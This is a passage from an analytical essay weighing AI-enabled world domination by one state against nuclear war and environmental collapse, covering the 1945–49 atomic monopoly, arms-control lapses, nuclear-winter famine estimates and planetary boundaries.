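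Some cases count against this view. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan in 1945 and rebuilt their political systems with hardly any armed resistance. Both countries had suffered total defeat, and many of their people preferred the occupation to the likely alternatives. In the 1990s, UN inspections, sanctions and the threat of bombing made Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes without an occupation. A country seeking to dominate the world might settle for similar control, leaving other governments to run services such as schools and rubbish collection, and using force only to stop them from building rival AI or weapons. Vietnam and Afghanistan are much better evidence against direct rule than against this more limited control.

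### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union, or even to disarm it.

| Year | American warheads | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | It proposes the Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | Officials brief President Truman on how few bombs there are |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
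| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

Even these numbers exaggerate what the United States could have done. In mid-1948 all 50 bombs were unassembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Churchill, by then out of office, said in 1948 that the West should press its demands before the Soviet Union got the bomb.

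Truman's government instead offered a plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control everything needed to make a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

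Stalin had little reason to accept the American plan. He would have had to open his territory to inspectors, stop his own bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons, and trust a United Nations in which most members sided with the United States. Soviet diplomats instead proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls. The UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

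The atomic monopoly didn't give the United States much power to coerce either. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe throughout these years, and local communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those particular aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. He supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin lifted the blockade.

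One explanation for this history is that the advantage was too small to be decisive. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people. The committee also thought the Soviet army would still be able to advance into western Europe, where it would have met little resistance, since the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. American leaders also did not know how soon the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely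 date was mid-1953.

The other explanation is restraint. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Truman said in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The small stockpile was itself partly a result of restraint, because a government seeking world domination would presumably have built bombs faster and kept a larger army.

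From 1945 to 1948, the United States' nuclear advantage was so small that an attack on the Soviet Union would probably have failed. That is enough to explain why Truman didn't attack, whatever he thought of the morality. It doesn't explain the next few years as well. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 warheads, while the Soviet Union had only about 120 and few ways of delivering them to American cities. The United States still didn't attack, though it had to consider what the Soviet Union could do to Europe. President Eisenhower considered preventive war and rejected it. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without governments or food. So restraint mattered too, and one reason for it was that nobody knew how to rule the territory they would have conquered.

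Neither explanation is very reassuring about a superintelligence. If the advantage was too small, the case is no guide to how a government would behave with a large enough one. If restraint was decisive, it was the restraint of two American presidents, and another leader might be less scrupulous. The monopoly is good evidence that having the most powerful weapon doesn't automatically give a country control of the world, but poor evidence that no possible weapon could.

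### How superintelligence might differ

Defenders of the domination argument reply that superintelligence would be much faster and broader than past technologies. The atomic bomb could destroy cities, but a superintelligence might also help find hidden laboratories, shoot down bombers, make steel and persuade people to change sides, all at once. It could speed its own adoption by helping to design the robots and factories it needs and advising officials on how to reorganise around it. If so, the slow adoption of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly superintelligence would spread.

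Some evidence suggests that AI research is already accelerating. METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises its findings: the company's benchmark scores rose as much in the last year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) takes the same assessment as a sign of what is coming, and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027. The futurist Ramez Naam expects very fast progress but no intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement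 loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Even on Patel's view, AI would first speed up work done on computers, but medical trials, weapons tests and factory construction take time for other reasons. The range of work AI could do may therefore be a better reply to the sceptics than its speed, especially on how one country could govern others.

Occupation takes enormous numbers of people. A common rule of thumb, given in a 2006 US Army manual, is at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, the United States would need nearly 160 million people to occupy every other country, and it has about 1.3 million on active duty. Past empires solved this problem by getting the people they conquered to do most of the work. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials could run British India, which had nearly 300 million people, because huge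 numbers of Indians served as clerks, policemen and soldiers. That dependence gave Indians some power over their rulers, and British rule became much harder to maintain once enough Indians refused to cooperate.

AI could remove that dependence. Software could translate, keep records and assess taxes, and the AI surveillance and robot police that Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear could keep order. The Vietnamese and Afghan insurgents survived partly because American soldiers often couldn't tell them from civilians, and mass surveillance might make such insurgents easier to identify. The world's car industry makes around 90 million vehicles a year, so an economy with fast-growing robot factories might produce 160 million robots in a few years.

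A robot army of that size would be hard to hide, though, and Winter-Levy points out that visible industrial build-ups give other states time to respond. The robots might let an invader govern a country that had already surrendered, but they wouldn't make a nuclear-armed government surrender if it could still destroy the invader's cities.

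## The view that nuclear war is the greater danger

People who think nuclear war is the greater danger point out that one government could start a nuclear war with weapons it already has, while dominating the world through AI would take far better AI than any country has now. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a forecast about technology. It also doesn't depend on anyone wanting to rule the world, since a nuclear war could begin with a false alarm.

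A nuclear war could also begin quickly. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and crews could launch the land-based missiles about five minutes later. Those missiles would take about half an hour to reach Russia, and missiles from a submarine near the Russian coast could arrive in half that time. Russia's leaders might have ten minutes to decide whether a warning was real and whether to fire their own missiles before the attack destroyed them.

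The strength of the case depends on how likely a nuclear war is and how many people it would kill. Serious estimates of each differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The weapons and the treaties

The world total of about 12,187 warheads includes many that Russia and the United States have retired and are slowly taking apart. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), about 9,745 were available for use in January, and armed forces had deployed about 4,012 of those with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

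Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, told 80,000 Hours that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and he thinks the reduction since then has made everyone much safer. But that reduction may soon end. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, explain that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Their estimate of the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, partly because they revised their figures for Russia.

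China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It has about 620 warheads, compared with about 4,400 usable ones in Russia and 3,700 in the United States, so even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either stockpile. Ruhl compares China's rise to a third gunman joining a duel between two outlaws. Each has to watch both of the others, and negotiations become more complicated. He grants that a third power might also make everyone more cautious. A more practical worry is that the three might be unable to talk in a crisis. When an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001, Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them.

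No treaty now limits the two biggest nuclear arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the limits. He later offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to join one.

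The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said Russia and the United States both saw a need to start arms talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Nearly eight months later, the talks had not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, puts much of the blame on Washington, writing that the Trump administration has failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026).

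On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. They announced no negotiations on limiting weapons.

The end of New START lets Russia and the United States load stored warheads onto missiles that have room for more. This doesn't make a full-scale war much more destructive, because the two countries could already destroy each other within the treaty's limits. Each will also know less about what the other is doing, since the treaty's data exchanges have ended, and military planners who lack information tend to assume the worst. These changes are a good reason to expect an arms race, but only weak evidence that a war is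 near.

The best-known warning of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, which a board of experts sets each year to symbolise how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists reasons including the war in Ukraine, the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and the arms race between the major powers. But the clock is a poor measure of nuclear risk, because the board also considers climate change, biological threats and AI, and doesn't attach a probability to any setting. The clock also stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the most dangerous fortnight in history.

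The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is more direct evidence. It lasted 88 hours, and the two countries used drones and missiles against each other for the first time. India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though SIPRI adds that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. The choice of targets is a reason for pessimism, though it is reassuring that the fighting stopped quickly.

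### How close the close calls came

People disagree about the Cold War's close calls in much the same way. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and dangerously hot inside. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

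That officer told his story about 40 years later, and some other Soviet submariners doubted it. In Arkhipov's version, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain could easily have concluded that he was under attack. Historians also disagree about how close the crisis as a whole came to war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. But both he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were looking for a way to avoid war, and the day after the submarine incident Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

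On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although popular accounts often say that he saved the world. His superiors would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack, and the radars would have detected nothing. But relations with the United States were unusually bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike.

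In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on higher alert. A group of presidential advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". But in 2020 the historian Simon Miles, who had studied records from the Soviet side, argued that Soviet leaders did not think the exercise was cover for a real attack.

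The absence of nuclear war so far fits a series of moderately dangerous incidents much better than a series of coin flips. If ten incidents had each had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about one in a thousand. At 5% each, it would have been about 60%. Ruhl's description of this record as "kind of a miracle" therefore seems too strong. A 5% risk per incident is still alarming, though, since nobody would accept such odds in any other safety system.

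### What 77 years without a nuclear war can prove

Small annual risks add up over a lifetime. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 75 years is 0.99^75, or about 47%, so the chance of at least one war is about 53%. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the chance of a war within 75 years is about 7%.

*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people could eat after a catastrophe, cites two models that put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, so an estimate of that size is not outlandish. Such models typically multiply the frequency of crises or false alarms by the chance that one would lead to war. History provides some evidence about the frequency, but the chance of escalation is mostly a guess.

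The long absence of nuclear war seems to support a lower estimate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so rival countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. Some have fought with conventional weapons, as India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. The table gives the chance of going 77 years without a nuclear war at several levels of annual risk, assuming the risk stays constant.

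| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of at least one in 75 years | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 68% |
| 1% | 53% | 46% |
| 2% | 78% | 21% |
| 4% | 95% | 4% |

Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis if it gives what happened less than a 5% chance. By that standard, 77 years without a nuclear war rule out only a constant annual risk above about 4%. With an annual risk of 1%, the chance of no nuclear war in that time would still have been nearly half. Someone who thought in 1949 that 1% and 0.1% were equally plausible should now think 0.1% is only about twice as plausible as 1%.

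The risk hasn't been constant, either. It was much higher in October 1962 than a year later, and the number of nuclear powers has grown from two in 1949 to nine now. Some changes have probably made war less likely, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban crisis. Others may have made it more likely, including the loss of treaties and, as Kimball fears, AI that leaves commanders less time to think. The historical average is therefore only a rough guide to next year's risk.

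The table also counts a nuclear war in which a country used one small weapon the same as a full exchange, although the smaller war would kill a tiny fraction as many people. Ruhl thinks the largest wars account for much of the expected harm because they are disproportionately worse than small ones.

### From burning cities to famine

A full nuclear exchange could kill hundreds of millions of people with blast, heat and radiation. The argument that it could kill billions depends on what happens to the smoke from the fires.

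The heat from a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires among the wreckage. If there is enough fuel, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises so fast that it pulls in strong winds from every side. This happened at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki, where hills sheltered part of the city. The rising air carries soot upwards. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it and lifts it into the stratosphere. There it blocks sunlight, so the land cools within weeks and less rain falls. Crops then grow too slowly or freeze before they ripen.

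Recent wildfires support one step in this account. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose high into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, and stayed there for months. But those fires lifted at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount scientists usually study for a nuclear war.

The most detailed estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and other climate and food scientists, who combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries. They studied six amounts of soot that a nuclear war could put into the atmosphere. Five represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth represents a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia.

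| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
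| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, the world's crops would provide about 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since the United Nations began keeping records in 1961. A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot would cut calories by up to 50%, and one that produced 150 million tonnes would cut them by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish could not make up the difference, because wild-caught sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

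The number of deaths depends heavily on what governments do. Xia's team assumed that all international trade in food would stop, that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country would distribute its food to keep as many people alive as possible. If countries instead divided food equally across the world, and people ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Governments are unlikely to be that generous during a famine, but keeping some trade going would save many people.

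In the model, the smallest war would kill about 4% of the population, too few to count as a global catastrophe, and the second would kill about 15%.

The biggest scenarios also assume more weapons than the countries involved could easily use today. India and Pakistan together have roughly 350 warheads, most of them probably far less powerful than 100 kilotons. The widely quoted estimate of more than two billion deaths therefore describes a war they might fight with larger future arsenals. The 4,400 weapons in the last scenario are more than all nine nuclear powers have deployed, and more than twice the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario. But many American and Russian warheads have yields well above 100 kilotons, so a smaller number could still burn a very large area.

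### The dispute over soot

All these estimates start from an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere, which is what scientists disagree about most. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that most studies predict severe global cooling if a large amount of soot reaches the stratosphere, but conflict on whether it would.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a war that earlier studies had also used, between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual figure of five million. But the great majority of it never rose above about 12 kilometres, so rain and snow would soon have removed it. They found only small effects on global temperature, limited to the first five years, and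 no nuclear winter. When they put five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere instead, their climate model produced cooling similar to what Robock's group had found. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how the fires and smoke behave, rather than how the climate responds.

Robock and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of city. Its fuel data came from a suburb of Atlanta, where buildings are far apart, and a crowded city in India or Pakistan would have much more fuel per square kilometre. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although urban fires can burn for hours. Reisner's team then ran simulations with more fuel and still thought that a war of this size was very unlikely to cause a nuclear winter.

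Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, published results in 2020 that help explain the disagreement. In their model, smoke stayed low and hardly affected the climate when there was little fuel on the ground, but dense fuel sent it into the upper atmosphere, where it cooled the planet for several years. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how much material would burn in a modern city and how much concrete rubble there would be to smother the flames.

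Real fires have not settled whether a nuclear war would cool the climate. In 1991 Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who developed the idea of nuclear winter, warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in Asia, but the smoke stayed too low to do so. American bombers burned large parts of more than 60 Japanese cities in 1945, and Robock found no global cooling afterwards that was clearly distinct from natural variation. These cases show that big fires don't always cool the world. But the fires in Kuwait burned oil wells rather than cities, and the Japanese fires were spread over six months, whereas a nuclear war could burn hundreds of cities in a week.

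Ross thinks the disagreement has a lot to do with where scientists work. Since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have usually predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have stressed the uncertainties. Being able to strike first would be much less useful if the smoke from destroying an enemy then caused the attacking country to starve. Ross argues that this gives the weapons laboratories a reason to doubt nuclear winter. But some of the university scientists want nuclear disarmament, which gives them a reason to believe in it, and neither side's motives can establish how high the smoke would rise.

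A National Academies committee reviewed this research in 2025 and did not endorse either group. It ran no models of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate's response to soot fairly well, but know much less about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how societies would react. The uncertainty also grows with each step from the explosions to the harvest. The committee therefore thought that nobody could yet give precise figures for the effects of any particular war. It wanted several teams to run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

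This uncertainty matters most for regional wars, where the height of the smoke could determine whether famine spreads beyond the region. It matters less for a full exchange, which would produce much more soot. If only a fifth of the 150 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, that would still be 30 million tonnes, and Xia's team predicted about 1.4 billion famine deaths from slightly less. If only a twentieth did, famine might kill a few hundred million. Even with no cooling, the explosions would kill about 360 million people by the same team's estimate, and the loss of fuel, fertiliser and shipping would cause hunger in countries that no bomb had hit.

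### Why some people would probably survive

Even in the largest scenario, about a billion people, many of them in the Southern Hemisphere, would still be alive and have enough to eat after two years. All the scenarios that the National Academies' committee thought plausible take place in the Northern Hemisphere, and slightly less smoke would reach the south. Australia does especially well in Xia's model because wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops, and its wheat harvest would fall only a little or even grow. But the model leaves out refugees and how farmers would manage without imported fuel and machinery.

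New Zealand, which exports most of the food it produces, is another likely refuge. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how the country could feed its people with hardy crops if all trade ended, including trade with Australia. Other researchers have looked for food that needs little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot, using foods such as seaweed and sugar made from wood. Making enough of these foods would depend on how much industry, energy and trade survived.

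The danger would also decline with time. The cooling would be worst in the first few years and would mostly end after about a decade, so survivors would face a long famine rather than a permanent one. Radioactive fallout fades much faster. Its intensity drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level after one hour. Fallout could kill huge numbers of people downwind of the targets, but it would not reach lethal levels everywhere on Earth.

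For these reasons, most analysts doubt that nuclear war would cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unlikely to do so directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats, such as a pandemic. If danger means permanent loss, this is the weakest part of the case for ranking nuclear war first. The world had about a billion people in 1800, and the survivors of a nuclear war would know far more about science and medicine than people did then. But they would also have damaged soils and fewer easily mined fuels, so recovery wouldn't be certain.

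The case is much stronger if danger is measured by the number of deaths. A war that killed a tenth as many people as the worst scenario would still kill more than 500 million, several times as many as the Second World War.

### What would change these estimates

We will not learn much about how likely a nuclear war is from more years without one. If another ten pass, the highest constant risk that we can't rule out from the record will fall only from about 3.8% a year to 3.4%. We can learn more from what governments do with their weapons. The risk would look higher if Russia and the United States loaded large numbers of stored warheads onto their missiles, if any major power resumed explosive nuclear tests, or if China began to keep many of its missiles armed and ready to launch on warning of an attack.

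The risk of nuclear war would look lower if Russia and the United States agreed to keep to New START's main limits, exchanged data on their forces and opened negotiations, which are the first steps the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends. Setting a date for the dialogue promised in Shenzhen would help a little, and a reliable crisis line that Chinese leaders answered would help more. Estimates based on close calls could rise or fall if Russia released more records from 1962 and 1983, particularly records of what Soviet commanders would have done after a warning.

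The use of a single nuclear weapon in war would outweigh most of this evidence. It would end the record of non-use since 1945, and the response would give the first real indication of whether countries can stop a nuclear war once it has started. If the fighting stopped there, that would be a reason to think nuclear use more likely than before, but less likely to lead to a full exchange.

Estimates of severity could change sooner. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, in the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Surveys of how much burnable material modern cities contain would help settle the disagreement between Los Alamos and Robock's group, as would having both simulate the same fire in the same city. If most of the soot stayed below the stratosphere even with dense fuel, the famine estimates for regional wars would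 fall sharply. Larger food reserves and successful trials of emergency crops would lower the expected number of deaths even if the higher soot estimates are right.

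## The view that environmental collapse is the greater danger

Scientists are already measuring environmental damage, whereas a nuclear war may never happen and AI may never let one country control the world. The world is roughly 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84% of the world's coral reef area was hot enough for corals to bleach, or lose the algae that feed them. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that August 2026 was the hottest month ever recorded.

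Some of this damage is irreversible. Extinct species do not come back, and much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the planet will stay warm long after emissions stop. *Third Notice*, a declaration of planetary emergency, warns of consequences that "could shape life on Earth for centuries". Environmental collapse also doesn't depend on anyone deciding to cause it, whereas a nuclear war starts only if somebody orders an attack. The climate will keep warming if billions of people carry on as they are.

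People who call environmental collapse the greatest danger may mean that environmental change will do severe harm, that it will cause some states to collapse, or that it will cause a global collapse. The evidence for severe harm is overwhelming, but severe harm alone would not make environmental change a greater danger than a full nuclear exchange.

### Nine boundaries, seven of them crossed

The best-known summary of the damage uses the nine planetary boundaries. A group of 28 scientists published the first set in 2009.

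To set a boundary, researchers choose something they can measure, such as the concentration of CO<sub>2</sub> in the air. They look at how much it varied during the Holocene, the unusually stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. They use computer models, studies of ecosystems and expert judgement to estimate where the risk of serious change starts to rise and where it becomes high. They set the boundary at the cautious end of that range. For most of the Holocene, the air contained about 260 to 280 parts per million (ppm) of CO<sub>2</sub>. The CO<sub>2</sub> boundary is 350 ppm, and the high-risk line is 450 ppm.

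The table gives some of the values that Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Health Check 2025*, reported.

| What researchers measure | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO<sub>2</sub> in the air (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Extra heating from human activity (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
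| Original forest still standing | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater (lower means more acidic) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |

The latest Planetary Health Check (2026) again found that seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed. Climate change, the loss of living nature, nutrient pollution and synthetic chemicals are in the high-risk zone, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are past their boundaries by a smaller margin. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles are still within safe limits.

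The seven boundaries have been crossed by very different amounts. Nitrogen use is more than two and a half times its boundary, while ocean acidification is less than 1% past its own. Researchers first counted the acidification boundary as crossed in 2025, after updating their data and methods. The boundary for synthetic chemicals is crossed if even one is released without adequate safety testing.

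*Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*, in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, explains that the risk grows the further and longer the world stays past a boundary. But CO<sub>2</sub> passed its boundary of 350 ppm in the late 1980s. Since then the world's population has grown by about three billion, and people on average live longer and are richer. This is good evidence that societies can cope for decades beyond a boundary, though not that they can do so indefinitely.

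### The dispute over biodiversity

Critics object most strongly to the boundary for biodiversity. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, argue that nobody has explained why passing a particular global extinction rate would cause ecosystems worldwide to collapse. When Polynesians settled Hawaii, they wiped out so many species that the global rate must have jumped. The losses had local consequences, but the critics see no reason to expect a global collapse from losing species that lived only on islands.

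The framework's main creators replied in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017) that they had never claimed biodiversity has a global tipping point, and that they assume most of the nine processes don't have one. A boundary marks where the risk starts to rise, so it can be useful even if there is no tipping point beyond it.

The reply is convincing, but it makes the number of crossed boundaries much weaker evidence that a collapse is coming. The researchers caused some of the confusion themselves, since the glossary of the 2025 health check describes boundaries as "thresholds". Estimates of where a real threshold might lie are too vague to help much. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* cites one estimate, which puts it between 30% and 90% of the original number of living things.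 Much of the world's land is already below 90%, the cautious end of that range, but most ecosystems still function. Either the effects take time to appear or that limit is too strict.

Another widely quoted figure is a 73% decline in wildlife since 1970, from the Living Planet Index. It is an average of changes across many populations, and Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) warns that it does not measure how many animals have been lost. Suppose one population stays at 1,000 animals and another falls from ten to one. The average decline is 45%, but the total number of animals has fallen by less than 1%.

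Pimm, Davies and Gittleman checked the index's African data in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes* (2026). Of 1,623 sets of counts, 65% contained only two to four counts. In the sets with at least seven, populations were on average growing or roughly stable. Most of the best-covered species are large mammals, which conservationists protect and count more carefully than insects or plants, so these averages don't show that African nature as a whole is doing well. Pimm and his colleagues call the state of biodiversity dire, but they object to the claim that it is collapsing everywhere at once.

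### Where the climate is heading

In its October 2026 annual report, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The 2.8°C figure is unchanged from the previous year, when UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered it from 3.1°C.

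The report also says the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. In UNEP's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the latest pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%. Countries would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> from the air over the century, equal to about eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

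Warming could be higher or lower than UNEP projects, even if its emissions forecast is right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, estimates that doubling the CO<sub>2</sub> in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. *Extinction of the human species* notes that this range made the most catastrophic scenarios look less likely, but that feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost are still uncertain.

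Forests and soils are another source of uncertainty. Land and oceans have absorbed about half of the CO<sub>2</sub> people have emitted. The amount that land absorbs has been fairly flat since about 2000, although emissions have grown. If drought and fire make forests absorb less, the same emissions will cause more warming.

### The Atlantic current and the ice sheets

Tipping points are one reason the harm might not increase in proportion to warming. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface, where it cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Meltwater and extra rain make the northern Atlantic less salty, so less water sinks and the current weakens. A weaker current then brings less salt north, which weakens it further. Past some point this could continue until the current shut down, even if the planet stopped warming.

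Feedbacks can speed up the loss of ice sheets. As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, where it melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. As the edge retreats inland, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster.

In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the research and estimated how much warming would push each system past its tipping point and how long the change would then take.

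| System | Warming needed: best estimate (range) | Time to complete: best estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
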